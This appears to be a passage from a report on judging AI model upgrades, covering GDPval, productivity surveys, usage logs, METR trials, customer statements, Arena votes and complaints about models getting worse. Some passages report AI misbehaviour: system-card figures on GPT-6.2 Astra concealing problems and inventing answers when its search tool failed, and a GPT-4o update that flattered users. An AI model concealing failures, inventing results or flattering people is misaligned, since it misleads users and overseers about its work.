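| Estimates from usage logs | Users, by what they bring to the model | A language model | A guess at the time without AI | Work done outside the conversation |
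| Surveys | The respondents | The respondents | Their idea of work without AI | Any measured time |
| Internal use | The vendor's staff | The vendor | An earlier period | Data that outsiders can check |
| Customer statements | The customer | The customer | Often unnamed models | Customers who saw no gain |

### Expert-graded work in GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, is one of the more careful designs. Patwardhan and colleagues report in *GDPval* (2025) that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accounting. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI published 220. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours and produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Other experts in the same occupation judge whether the model's work is better than, as good as or worse than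 a human's, without knowing which is which.

The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work is at least as good as the human's. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports 70.9% for GPT-5.2, against 38.8% for GPT-5, 59.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. All four models are compared with the same human work, so these scores help someone choosing between them.

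Vendors' studies of real work help less with a particular upgrade. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than a month before GPT-5.2, but the GDPval comparison is between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5. A customer already using GPT-5.1 can't tell how much of the 32.1-point gain came after that version. Kahn does give the gain over GPT-5.1 on SWE-bench Pro, which was almost 5 points.

The scores also don't show regressions, just as the insurer's totals didn't. GPT-5.2 fell short of the human expert in 29.1% of comparisons, and a law firm would want to know whether GPT-5 had matched the expert in any of those that involved documents like the firm's.

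In the GDPval research, two expert judges reached the same verdict only about 71% of the time, so a customer with different tastes might rank the models differently. The tasks are also as neatly defined as those in other benchmarks, with full instructions and only one attempt.

Researchers at MIT FutureTech, outside the AI companies, have used a similar method on a larger scale (Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2026). They collected more than 17,000 evaluations of AI work from people who do the jobs in question, covering about 3,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. In preliminary results, they found that AI improved steadily across a wide range of tasks, with little evidence of sudden leaps on a few. If that pattern holds, a typical upgrade will make a model somewhat better at most of an office's work, and few users will see gains close to the largest ones in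 a release table.

### Time saved, according to users

Near the top of its GPT-5.2 announcement, OpenAI reports that the average ChatGPT Enterprise user says AI saves them 40 to 60 minutes a day. That is 3.3 to 5 hours over a five-day week. The figure comes from a survey of about 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, which OpenAI published the same month.

The workers were comparing their day with ChatGPT to an imagined day without it. Their companies didn't have GPT-5.2 yet, so the workers can't have been describing it. The survey may be good evidence for buying ChatGPT, but it doesn't measure what the upgrade adds. If anything, the workers reported a benefit that the customer would keep by staying with the earlier model.

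*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., September 2026), a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, has the same limit. The 637 scientists surveyed in the US and UK estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day.

About 41% of the scientists also said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said that it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. A laboratory whose microscope is already fully booked would gain little from a model that produces ideas faster.

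Even an accurate estimate of time saved can overstate the benefit. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about the value they created with AI, because questions about speed can give a different answer. For example, someone might spend one hour using AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand. They can honestly report saving nine hours, but if they would never have built it by hand, the company may have gained only a slightly nicer chart.

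### Time saved, according to the logs

Usage logs don't depend on people's memory, because they record what people asked for. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations from its app and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average and that AI had cut the time by about 80%.

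The method covers far more kinds of work than any trial could, and its results could be compared across models. But nobody observed the 90 minutes. Anthropic tested Claude's estimates on software tasks with known durations and found them informative but somewhat less accurate than the developers' own. It also acknowledges that the method leaves out time people spend on the task after the conversation ends, including checking the answer.

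This omission can be large. With an 80% saving, a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes in the conversation. If the user then spends 25 minutes checking and correcting the result, the task takes 43 minutes in total and the saving is 52%.

METR (2026) tried a similar method on 5,305 records of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change to OpenAI's Codex software. By these estimates, one contributor's output would have taken more than 24 hours by hand on a small but growing share of working days.

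In both cases the judge estimates the cost of reproducing the work, which can be much higher than its value. People also give the model the tasks it does best. Someone who saves 90% of the time on a tenth of their tasks will have a very impressive log, but they save only about 9% of their total working time if those tasks are as long as the rest.

### METR's trials with real developers

METR tested time savings directly in 2025. As Willison explained when the results came out, it recruited 16 experienced developers to work on tasks from their own open-source projects and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. There were 246 tasks, according to Dubach, a blogger who reviewed the evidence on coding tools.

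The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had shortened them by 20%.

This result doesn't refute OpenAI's figure of 40 to 60 minutes saved a day. The participants were experts using early 2025 tools on large projects they knew thoroughly, and a marketing assistant writing product descriptions may save a great deal of time. But the participants' beliefs differed from the measurements by 39 points, far more than the improvement most people could hope for between last quarter's model and this one, so a survey that can be off by that much can't detect the effect of an upgrade.

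METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study. METR (2026) reports what happened over more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | A one-hour task takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (early 2025) | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 minutes |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 minutes |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 minutes |

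Several things had changed besides the models. Developers had moved to tools that carry out whole tasks by themselves, such as Claude Code and Codex. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour and recruited from a wider range of projects. Most importantly, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they feared having to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

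METR therefore considers the results unreliable and probably too low, since the missing people and tasks are likely to be those that gain most. It believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

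People who turn down paid work to avoid losing a tool must value it, though they may value the reduced effort as much as the time saved. But both trials compare AI with no AI. The developers used whichever tools were current, so the trials can't show which new model, if any, was worth switching to.

### The cost of redoing work

People misjudge time savings partly because they remember the quick successes and forget the repairs. In the first METR trial, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and they also spent time reading and rejecting the others.

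The proposal that takes 60 minutes by hand and 40 with the new model shows how much this matters. A third of the time seems to be saved. But if one result in four is so poor that someone has to start again by hand, the expected time is

40 + ¼ × 60 = 55 minutes,

and the saving is 5 minutes, or 8%. If the share of failures rises to one in three, the saving disappears. In general, with *T* minutes by hand, *t* minutes with the model and a share *p* of results redone, the expected time is *t* + *pT*, so the model saves time only if *p* is less than (*T* − *t*)/*T*.

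The same formula can compare two models. Suppose a rival model takes only 30 minutes but fails 40% of the time. A study that stops the clock at the first draft would show the rival saving half the time, compared with a third for the first model. But the rival's expected time is 30 + 0.4 × 60 = 54 minutes, only one minute less than the first model's. If the rival instead took 40 minutes and failed 10% of the time, its expected time would be 46 minutes, but a first-draft study would show no difference between the two models.

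OpenAI's speed claim for GDPval leaves out these repairs. It reported that GPT-5.2 produced the work more than 11 times as fast as the experts, which would be about 38 minutes for a seven-hour task. If an expert needs an hour to review each result and redoes the 29.1% that fall short, the average task takes 38 + 60 + 0.291 × 420 = 220 minutes, and the gain shrinks to less than twofold. This estimate is deliberately harsh, because a result slightly worse than an expert's rarely needs redoing from scratch. A gain of nearly twofold would still be excellent, but a firm that planned its staffing around an 11-fold gain would have far too few people.

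All these calculations are right only if the reviewer notices every failure. A mistake that reaches a client does more damage than the time lost redoing the work, so buyers should eventually work out how much each accepted result costs in money as well as how many minutes it takes.

### Customer statements

A statement is most useful to someone replacing a model if it names a measure, a figure and the earlier model. The table applies that test to some of the statements that OpenAI and Anthropic have published:

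| Customer | New model | Measure | Figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey (legal AI) | GPT-6 Astra | Quality on legal tasks | None | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Jane Street (trading) | GPT-6 Astra | In-house coding and trading tests | None | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Higgsfield AI (creative tools) | GPT-6 Astra | Tokens used | Up to 20% fewer | Unnamed models |
| Cognition (coding agents) | GPT-6 Astra | In-house testing benchmark | None | None |
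| Vercel (web hosting) | Claude Fable 5.2 | Time to finish projects | Weeks, then a few days | Unnamed models |
| Datadog (software monitoring) | Claude Fable 5.2 | None | None | None |
| Cognition | Claude Fable 5 | Hardest part of FrontierCode | About 10%, then about 30% | Earlier Opus model |

The first four come from OpenAI's Astra post, and none of them has both a figure and a named earlier model. Higgsfield's "up to 20%" gives only the best case, and the rival might be a model that nobody else would consider. Harvey's is more useful because it describes specific behaviour. Its head of applied research says Astra points out unsupported assumptions and turns gaps in the evidence into suggestions for the draft. A law firm could check for this in an afternoon with five of its own files.

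Franzen reports the two Fable 5.2 statements and notes that Anthropic selected them. Joe Haddad, a Vercel engineer, said the new model finished projects in a few days after his team had spent weeks on them with other models. The gain may be real, but the earlier weeks probably produced notes, partial code and a better understanding of the problem, and nobody gave the old models another few days from the same starting point. Franzen suggests measuring how long a change takes to get through review and how often someone has to redirect the model, which any engineering team could do for itself.

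Only the last statement in the table meets all three conditions. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cognition says it suspected a bug when Fable 5 scored about 30%, but then found that the score matched its engineers' daily experience. Cognition's coding agents run on several vendors' models, so it gains from appearing in several launches. Three months later it called Astra state-of-the-art on a different in-house test. Both statements could be true, but a reader of either post alone would think that the model it described was Cognition's favourite.

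Customer statements are especially helpful when they include cases where the customer doesn't use the new model. In Anthropic's *Securing the frontier*, the programming-tools company JetBrains calls Opus a workhorse that will reliably get the job done, and keeps Fable 5 for problems where the user isn't sure how to proceed. It also describes a fault in Opus 4.8, which kept trying to fetch outside resources during Java tasks. A team that has never seen this fault has less reason to pay for a model that fixes it.

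The largest gap in this evidence is the customers the vendor didn't quote. Suppose 200 companies get early access to a model that is no better than its predecessor on average, but one company in ten happens to have work that suits it. The vendor would have 20 delighted customers, enough to fill a release post with sincere statements. Some companies also reappear from one launch to the next. Harvey, for example, was among the early testers that Kahn lists for GPT-5.2.

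Mowshowitz believes that AI writes the customer statements in Anthropic's Fable 5.2 post, though he finds recent statements more substantial than older ones. Their wording is therefore weak evidence of customers' enthusiasm, but the tasks they mention are useful ones to test.

### Anthropic's claims about its own work

Vendors also point to their own staff, who use the new models earlier and more heavily than most customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Outsiders cannot test whether the migrations would have been infeasible without the models. The same post reports that the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. That claim is easier to check, because a computer can verify a formal proof, but there is no Fable 5.1 time for comparison.

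Anthropic's productivity figures vary widely with the measure. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He calculates that coding agents have made researchers more than twice as productive if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is questionable because many patches that pass their tests would not be merged.

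Anthropic's staff have also reported that its Mythos model made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean Mythos helps the company as much as everyone working four times as fast at everything, including meetings, without any AI. The essay says this is very unlikely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also cites its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

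METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside check so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free tokens for the work.

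METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

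The result broadly supports Anthropic and suggests that the company had been cautious in public. Anthropic's August report described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. So the same company can report eightfold, fourfold or roughly twofold gains, depending on whether it counts code, asks its staff or measures how fast its models improve.

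But readers can't check METR's work, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other AI developers, which is a sensible commercial reason. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR discloses that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

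AP (2026) summarized the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. For customers, this mostly means they will have to keep deciding whether to replace their current model. The faster pace doesn't show that the next model will suit a particular job, since METR is uncertain how far benchmark progress on well-specified tasks carries over to the wider world.

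METR (2026) also evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks. METR based this judgement mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary. The judgement is still better evidence for an upgrade than any of Anthropic's productivity figures, at least for research engineers.

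### What to ask about a study, and what only vendors know

These questions take a few minutes and will rule out most vendor studies as a reason to upgrade:

- Did anyone use the earlier model on the same tasks, and is it the model that the buyer has now?
- Who chose the tasks, and could they leave out those that suited the model badly, or those that suited it best?
- Did someone measure the time, or did a person or a model estimate it?
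- Does the time include checking, corrections and results that people threw away?
- Would anyone have done the work without AI?
- How many people or customers took part, and what happened to those who don't appear in the results?
- Could the vendor edit or withhold any of the findings?

A study that fails the first question may still be useful to a company that has no AI at all.

Vendors could answer most of these questions much better than outsiders can, because they have the logs of both models and could randomly send some of their app's requests to the earlier model and some to the new one. They could then compare how often people ask again, correct the answer, switch models or give up. If users ask again after 10% of the earlier model's answers, a comparison with 100,000 requests to each model has a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points, so a vendor could detect a drop to 9.7%.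 A company with 1,000 requests to each would have a standard error of 1.3 points, which is too large to detect that drop.

Vendors also know how often safeguards block ordinary requests, and how much time and reasoning each model uses across millions of jobs. They have some good reasons to publish little of this, including customers' privacy and contracts that forbid them to keep the data, but they could release totals by type of work without revealing anyone's conversations. A table showing how often users of the new and earlier models had to ask again for a spreadsheet, a translation or a bug fix would help buyers more than a page of customer statements.

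Even then, the vendor sees only what happens inside its product. If a user copies a report into an email, only the user's own company can tell whether they sent it unchanged or spent an hour rewriting it first.

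## What preference votes, early reviews and complaints can show

Users see the checking and rewriting that a vendor's logs don't record, and many describe it online within hours of a release. Their accounts can conflict badly with the benchmark table published with the release, and the conflict was unusually sharp for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

### Record scores and hostile reviews

OpenAI released the model on November 17 at a token price 20% below GPT-6 Astra's. Besides its perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, it set records on two science benchmarks, according to Newsroom America. On one of them, Terminal-Bench Science, it scored nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. It also solved 7 of 68 research mathematics problems in a test by Epoch AI, where the previous record was 3.

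凤凰网 reports that the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called the model basically unusable eight minutes after the launch. 新智元's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026) reports that Theo Browne, a programmer with a large following among developers, called it OpenAI's worst model release ever. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who is usually patient with new models, found it unstable and strange, and thought it was OpenAI's first frontier release since GPT-4.5 without clear progress.

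Browne tested the model before its release and wrote his review as a letter to OpenAI. In an example that Willison quotes, Browne asked Astra to make a new level for the game Outer Wilds and left it to work. Two hours later it had stopped to ask him, "does r24's reviewer write it's clips to 24_g521.mp4 or 24_p11.mp4?" Browne had never heard of these files, so he couldn't answer. He ended up running a second agent on a timer to check whether Astra had stopped again.

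Browne's longest test was to rewrite the compiler for the programming language TypeScript in another language, Rust. Earlier OpenAI models had used more than $300,000 of tokens on this without real progress, while Claude Opus had finished in two weeks for about $20,000. Astra worked for seven days without improving anything. It fixated on an instruction to make the program smaller, and made the compiler 56% slower. Browne told it to forget about size and work on speed, but it worked for four more days without changing any code.

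The same critics also found a lot to like. Browne called Astra an excellent code reviewer that catches problems other models miss, and world-class at 3D work and games. It also designed a server arrangement that saves him $25,000 a month. Mollick used it to build an interactive space elevator. The Chinese review *GPT-6.2 Astra刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (爱范儿, 2026) concluded after trying the model that the criticism was a little unfair.

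OpenAI accepted part of the criticism. Sam Altman wrote on launch day that the company had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with" and would prioritise this in upcoming releases. According to Keverenge, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI added that the company had changed the models substantially in the last three or four days before launch, and that some reviewers had probably missed the improvements.

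If that were the main problem, opinion should have recovered once everyone had the final version. But Mowshowitz still found mostly negative reactions ten days later. Those reactions aren't a survey, and the early reviews may have influenced later ones, but the late changes clearly didn't win over most of the people posting.

### First on GDPx and weak at software engineering

The best evidence that the critics had missed something came from GDPx, a benchmark from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields where the firm expects AI to matter most, such as chip design, law, biology and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4% and Google's best model with 10.9%. The tasks are so hard that the top score was 12% when the benchmark was released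 on November 1.

Astra's lead of 2.9 points equals about six tasks. Much of it may come from alignment, where Astra scored 37.6% and Fable 9.3%. If the 11 fields count equally, that difference alone adds 2.6 points to Astra's overall lead. But the lead doesn't depend on that one field, because OpenAI also comes first on a second leaderboard that leaves out alignment, cybersecurity and biology and gives partial credit for the hardest legal and finance tasks.

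Kan and colleagues think that opinion on social media mostly reflects how pleasant a model is to work with, because few of the people posting have problems hard enough to push the best models to their limits. They agree that OpenAI's new models are extremely unpleasant to work with and blame how OpenAI trained them, but they are guessing from outside the company.

This explanation fits the person who asks a model for a dinner menu, but it doesn't fit Browne, whose compiler project was too hard for several earlier models. A simpler explanation is that many of the most vocal reviewers write software. Kan and colleagues themselves rate Astra as bad at software engineering, which fits its flat score on the Coding Agent Index. Mowshowitz notes that its gains on GDPx were concentrated in science-heavy fields, so a chemist and a programmer could have opposite opinions of the model and both be right.

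Some less prominent scores also support the critics. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's system card reports that when Astra met an obstacle such as a missing file, it concealed the problem 22.28% of the time, compared with 11.09% for the earlier model. When its search tool failed, it made up an answer in 23.00% of API tests, up from 7.58%. On Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, its hallucination rate rose from 50% to 59%. Users who had to check every report from Astra could have found a warning in the system card, though not in the headline benchmarks.

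### Why a better score can come with a worse experience

Most benchmarks grade the result and ignore the conversation that led to it. When Browne's project became slow to copy, Astra wrote him four paragraphs about how his package manager stores files. Claude Opus 5.5 told him his disk was slow. A benchmark that checked only for a correct diagnosis might pass both answers, but most people would much rather read the shorter one.

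Vague requests, which benchmarks mostly avoid, are also easy to misread. Browne presumably didn't want a smaller compiler if it was much slower. In September, OpenAI had claimed "substantial improvements in understanding user intent" for GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz found that its successor could solve extremely hard problems but had great trouble working out what the user wanted.

SemiAnalysis credits much of Astra's high alignment score to healthcare and insurance tasks in which the model asks permission before it acts. A hospital would want that, but the same behavior can annoy users when it holds up an unattended overnight job.

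Users can also experience a change in a model's defaults as a loss of ability. In April, Parrott (2026) reviewed Claude Opus 4.7 in *Vibe Check* for Every, a company that publishes a newsletter and builds AI products. The model passed the hardest coding benchmark Every uses, but it had stopped filling in gaps in loosely worded requests. Without a detailed brief, it hedged, stalled or guessed wrong. A user who had always written detailed briefs might have noticed only the improvement.

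Many people have spent months adjusting their prompts to the earlier model. Creator Economy, a newsletter, describes trying GPT-6 Astra on podcast production with written instructions that specify the format. Astra ignored some of the rules, even after the writer simplified the instructions and removed conflicts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had followed the rules. The writer had planned to move every ChatGPT task to Astra and called this fault more or less a deal breaker. Better wording might still have fixed it, but having to rewrite instructions that already worked adds to the work of upgrading.

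When most of the work is easy, as it was at the accounting firm, users will notice slower replies or a colder tone long before they notice the new model's extra ability.

### The protest over GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which scored higher on most benchmarks. Thousands of users protested. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert* reports that users found GPT-5 cold and clinical. Many had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmth, and some treated it as a companion or a fiction-writing partner. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In November it released GPT-5.1, with eight preset personalities and a more conversational manner.

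The protesters didn't dispute that GPT-5 was better at mathematics, but they had lost something they valued that the release table didn't measure. OpenAI could have avoided much of the anger by keeping both models available for a while.

The protest is a poor guide to what most users wanted, however. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The figure understates demand, since only paying customers could choose the model and they had to find it in a menu. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people, enough to fill a forum with sincere complaints while nearly everyone else has moved on.

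### How reviews and complaints mislead

People with a strong opinion post more often than people without one. A new model might have 100,000 users, of whom 70,000 find it better than the old one and 30,000 find it worse. If 0.5% of the satisfied users and 2% of the dissatisfied ones post about it, there will be 350 posts of praise and 600 complaints. Someone reading these posts would conclude that most users dislike the model.

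Novelty, by contrast, usually favors the new model. *GPT-6 Astra* got the most-liked launch post in OpenAI's history, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, which asked what miracle it would take to meet such expectations. New models produce striking demonstrations on the first day because a drawing or a small game takes minutes to make and can be judged at a glance. Finding out whether the game still works after twenty changes takes much longer. Every's reviewers kept some of GPT-6 Astra's writing and designs, but warned in *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable* that a beautiful first result isn't always a finished product. Claude Fable 5.1 still did better on the complicated apps they tested.

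A short trial can also give an unlucky result. Willison asked several models to animate the city of Yonkers standing up as a giant robot and stomping around New York, and neither GPT-6.2 model matched Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon. Using the same prompt for every model makes the comparison fairer, but it is still a single task. Willison then used Astra for a much more ordinary job, making a video comparing the two animations, and the result was good enough to publish.

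Vendors choose who gets early access, which matters even if every tester is honest. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, tested GPT-6 Astra before launch on more than 20 billion tokens and found it fully capable of an AI engineer's work. Even at the lowest price on OpenAI's list, $1 per million tokens of repeated input, that test would cost at least $20,000. Few buyers could run such a trial, and the result mostly interests other engineers. Early testers don't always praise the model, as Browne and Shumer showed, but most of them build software or write about AI for a living, so a bookkeeper is unlikely to find a review by someone who does the same work.

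The same fact can also be presented as criticism or as praise. 新智元 claimed in its headline that OpenAI's own staff had dropped GPT-6.2 Astra overnight, citing unnamed sources who said that engineers were using GPT-6.2 Sol instead. OpenAI had itself announced that many of its employees use Sol by default, as Newsroom America reports, and presented this as a reason to buy Sol. The company sells Sol for everyday work at a quarter of Astra's token price, so employees could have ordinary reasons for choosing it.

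Specific complaints are more useful to a buyer than verdicts like "unusable" because a buyer can test them. Browne, Every's reviewers and others independently described the same two faults in GPT-6.2 Astra: long unproductive loops and stopping before the job was done. When several people working on different projects report the same fault, it is probably real, and a buyer can check for it in an afternoon.

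### Counting votes instead of reading posts

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, collects opinions more systematically. Visitors type their own requests, choose the better of two anonymous answers or declare a tie, and learn the models' names only afterwards. Hiding the names removes the effect of the brand, and because visitors write their own requests, a model can't have memorised the answers.

Arena turns the votes into ratings on a scale borrowed from chess. If model A is rated *d* points above model B, the share of votes that A should win against B is

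1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

The site calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes at once, so it can compare two models that have rarely met. The formula gives these results:

| Rating gap | Higher model's share of votes |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51% |
| 25 points | 54% |
| 50 points | 57% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |

A 25-point lead, which may separate first place from fifth, means that voters prefer the higher-rated model's answer in about 54 of 100 pairs. It takes about 1,500 direct votes between the two models to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If many people each tried both models on 20 requests of their own, about three in ten would correctly find that the lower-rated model won more often on their requests.

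The overall rating also doesn't show which kinds of request a model does well on. A model that wins 70% of votes on a fifth of the requests and 50% on the rest gets 54% overall (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50), the same as a model that wins 54% on every kind of request. If that fifth is programming, the lead doesn't matter to someone choosing a model for translation. Arena publishes separate rankings for some kinds of request, and these are usually more useful than the overall list.

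Voters mostly judge visible features such as length, formatting and tone. They seldom check whether a long answer is correct, and they never live with its consequences. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version did well in comparisons with real users, although some of OpenAI's expert testers had said it felt slightly off. It flattered people and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In this case a few testers' vague opinions were a better warning than a large number of votes.

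### The Llama 4 version that nobody could download

Meta released its Llama 4 models that same month and advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it second on the leaderboard. But the version on Arena was an "experimental" one that Meta had tuned for conversation, and it wrote long, chatty answers full of emoji. The version that customers could download behaved differently, and it ranked 32nd when Arena added it a few days later.

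Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but few readers noticed. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. They published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could see what voters saw, and changed their rules to require fair and reproducible submissions. Arena also offers a ranking, known as style control, that adjusts for length and formatting. The experimental Maverick ranked fifth there and second without the adjustment, so style explained part of its success but far from all.

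The incident strengthened the case made by *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which appeared at the end of the month and revealed that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before the launch. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from Arena's contests, while 83 models with openly published weights had together received about 30%. A company can use that data to train its next model for the kinds of requests that Arena's visitors make. In the paper's experiment, such training raised a model's win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%.

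Arena's operators replied that they had publicly announced the private tests a year earlier and that companies could ask to test as many models as they wanted. They also argued, correctly, that testing helps developers find out which version people prefer. If Meta had released the version that did best, its customers would have benefited from the votes. A buyer should therefore check that the name on the leaderboard exactly matches that of the model on sale.

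### When users say that a model got worse

Users may complain that a new model is worse than its predecessor, or that a model has become worse since its release. The September 2026 complaints about GPT-6 Astra from Creator Economy and Every were of the first kind. They compared Astra with other models, so no hidden change to Astra was needed to explain them. Claims of decline are harder to judge because the earlier behaviour can no longer be observed and few people have kept a record of it.

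Users sometimes claim that a model has been weakened even when nothing has changed. On GPT-6.2 Astra's launch day, Browne predicted that users' amazement would turn to doubt, and that by the fifth day people would be asking whether OpenAI had secretly weakened the model. He could predict this because, after many launches, users try harder tasks as their trust grows and stop being impressed by what works.

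Luck also produces complaints. A user who gives a model 20 tasks a week and gets 90% of them done correctly will see two failures a week on average, but at least five in about one week out of 23. In any given week, more than 4,000 out of 100,000 such users will see at least five failures, and some of them will report that the model has gotten worse.

But user complaints are sometimes correct. In September 2025 Anthropic confirmed that three faults in its servers had made Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One fault sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, to servers set up for much longer documents. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong server. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because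 of high demand, and admitted that its own tests hadn't detected what users were reporting.

In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed another set of complaints. This time it had caused the problems itself through three changes to Claude Code:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default effort level from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Quicker but less capable work |
| Deleted old reasoning when a user returned after an hour, and by mistake kept doing so on every later turn | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetful, repetitive sessions |
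| Told the model to write shorter replies | April 16 to 20 | A 3% drop on one coding evaluation |

Effort level, retained reasoning and added instructions can also change a benchmark score by many points. These settings had changed but the underlying model had not, so people were correct to say that it was the same model, and others were correct to say that it had become worse.

These confirmed cases had features that a buyer can look for in other complaints. The problems began around particular dates and affected one product or one kind of server. In the 2025 case, symptoms such as stray Thai characters were also hard to blame on users' expectations. A vendor's denial isn't conclusive, since Anthropic's tests had missed the first set of faults.

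### Fixed daily tests

One remedy is to ask the same questions every day and record the answers, as *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) does with 16 models and about 100 short tasks. The models identify a bird from a photograph, decode a word, read a transit map or find a phrase in a long text. Each model gets one attempt at each task, and a program accepts only answers that exactly match the expected one. A complete run costs less than $50, though the researchers test the most expensive models less often to save money. They keep the questions private so that vendors can't train on them.

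Over two weeks in August 2026, every model's score rose and fell from day to day with no steady trend. The order of the models also changed. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on August 17 but lost to it on August 23 and 26. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that models may both improve and degrade after release, but chance is a simpler explanation for most of these swings. With 100 tasks and an average accuracy of 73%, chance could move a day's score by about 4.4 points in either direction, and the averages of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 were only one point apart. Averaging seven days would cut the noise to about 1.7 points.

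An earlier trial run is more suggestive. Between July 20 and 28, GPT-5.6 Sol's results appeared to get worse within days, and on July 29 OpenAI reported on X that it had changed the model after release. Changes can be larger over longer periods. *GardenBench* cites a well-known comparison in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. The comparison attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. As with Opus 4.7, a prompt that suited the earlier version no longer worked.

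Daily tests can miss faults like the confirmed ones. GardenBench sends its questions through the API without tools, so it would have missed Anthropic's three changes in 2026, which affected Claude Code but not the API. The 2025 routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests, or about one question in a run of 100. A daily test can show whether a model has become much worse at the test's own questions, which is enough to dismiss some rumours, but it can't rule out a fault in a different product or one that affects only a few users.

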